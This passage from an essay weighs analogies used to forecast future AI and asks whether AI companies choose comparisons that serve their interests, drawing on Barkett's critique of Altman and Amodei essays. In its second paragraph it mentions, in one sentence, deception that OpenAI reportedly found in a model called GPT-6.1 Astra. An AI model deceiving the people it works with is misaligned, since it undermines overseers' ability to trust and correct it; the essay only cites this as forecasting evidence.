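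Defenders of analogies reply that nobody can describe future AI systems directly, because they don't exist yet. People who expect future AI to be helpful and well integrated into society because current AI is heading that way are also reasoning from the familiar to the unfamiliar. Calling this a straightforward extrapolation only makes the comparison harder to see. Stating an analogy openly at least lets other people examine the assumptions behind a forecast.

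The defenders are right that forecasts need a comparison, but some comparisons are much closer than others. Next year's models will probably have far more in common with this year's, including their training methods and owners, than with chimpanzees or countries. So the deception that OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence about its successors than any animal's behavior is. More distant comparisons are useful mainly for suggesting behaviors that current models haven't yet shown, which researchers can then look for.

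### Who gains from the comparison?

Companies may also choose comparisons that serve their interests. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) accuses OpenAI and Anthropic of this, based on a close reading of two essays from 2024. These are *The Intelligence Age* by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which Amodei first used the phrase "country of geniuses".

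Barkett finds four moves in both essays. The writers deny being prophets while making prophecies, present advanced AI as the next stage of history, fit their admissions of risk into a hopeful story, and make their companies seem indispensable without describing them as businesses. In Barkett's view, this gives the companies authority over the future of AI and makes other ways of governing it hard to imagine.

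Amodei's later thought experiment partly fits this charge. His country just appears somewhere, so readers working out how to respond are unlikely to ask whether anyone should have been allowed to build it. But a company that describes its future product as the worst security threat in a century is also inviting governments to regulate it, and Amodei's list of worries includes a rogue company using the country to dominate everyone else. Such warnings might also make the company look important, but if both boasts and warnings count as evidence of self-interest, it's hard to see what would count against the charge.

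Barkett acknowledges that close reading can't show how audiences respond. The comparison also covers only company leaders. If academics and charities make the same four moves when they write about AI, the companies' position can't fully explain them.

Even if Barkett is right about the motives, the comparison may still be sound. When a company stands to gain from a comparison, readers have good reason to look for what it has left out, and to be careful with claims that only the company can check, such as what its unreleased models can do. Anthropic, for example, could gain from export controls that hold back its Chinese competitors. But the argument for those controls depends partly on the claim that chips limit how many instances a country can run, which anyone can check with public figures and some arithmetic.
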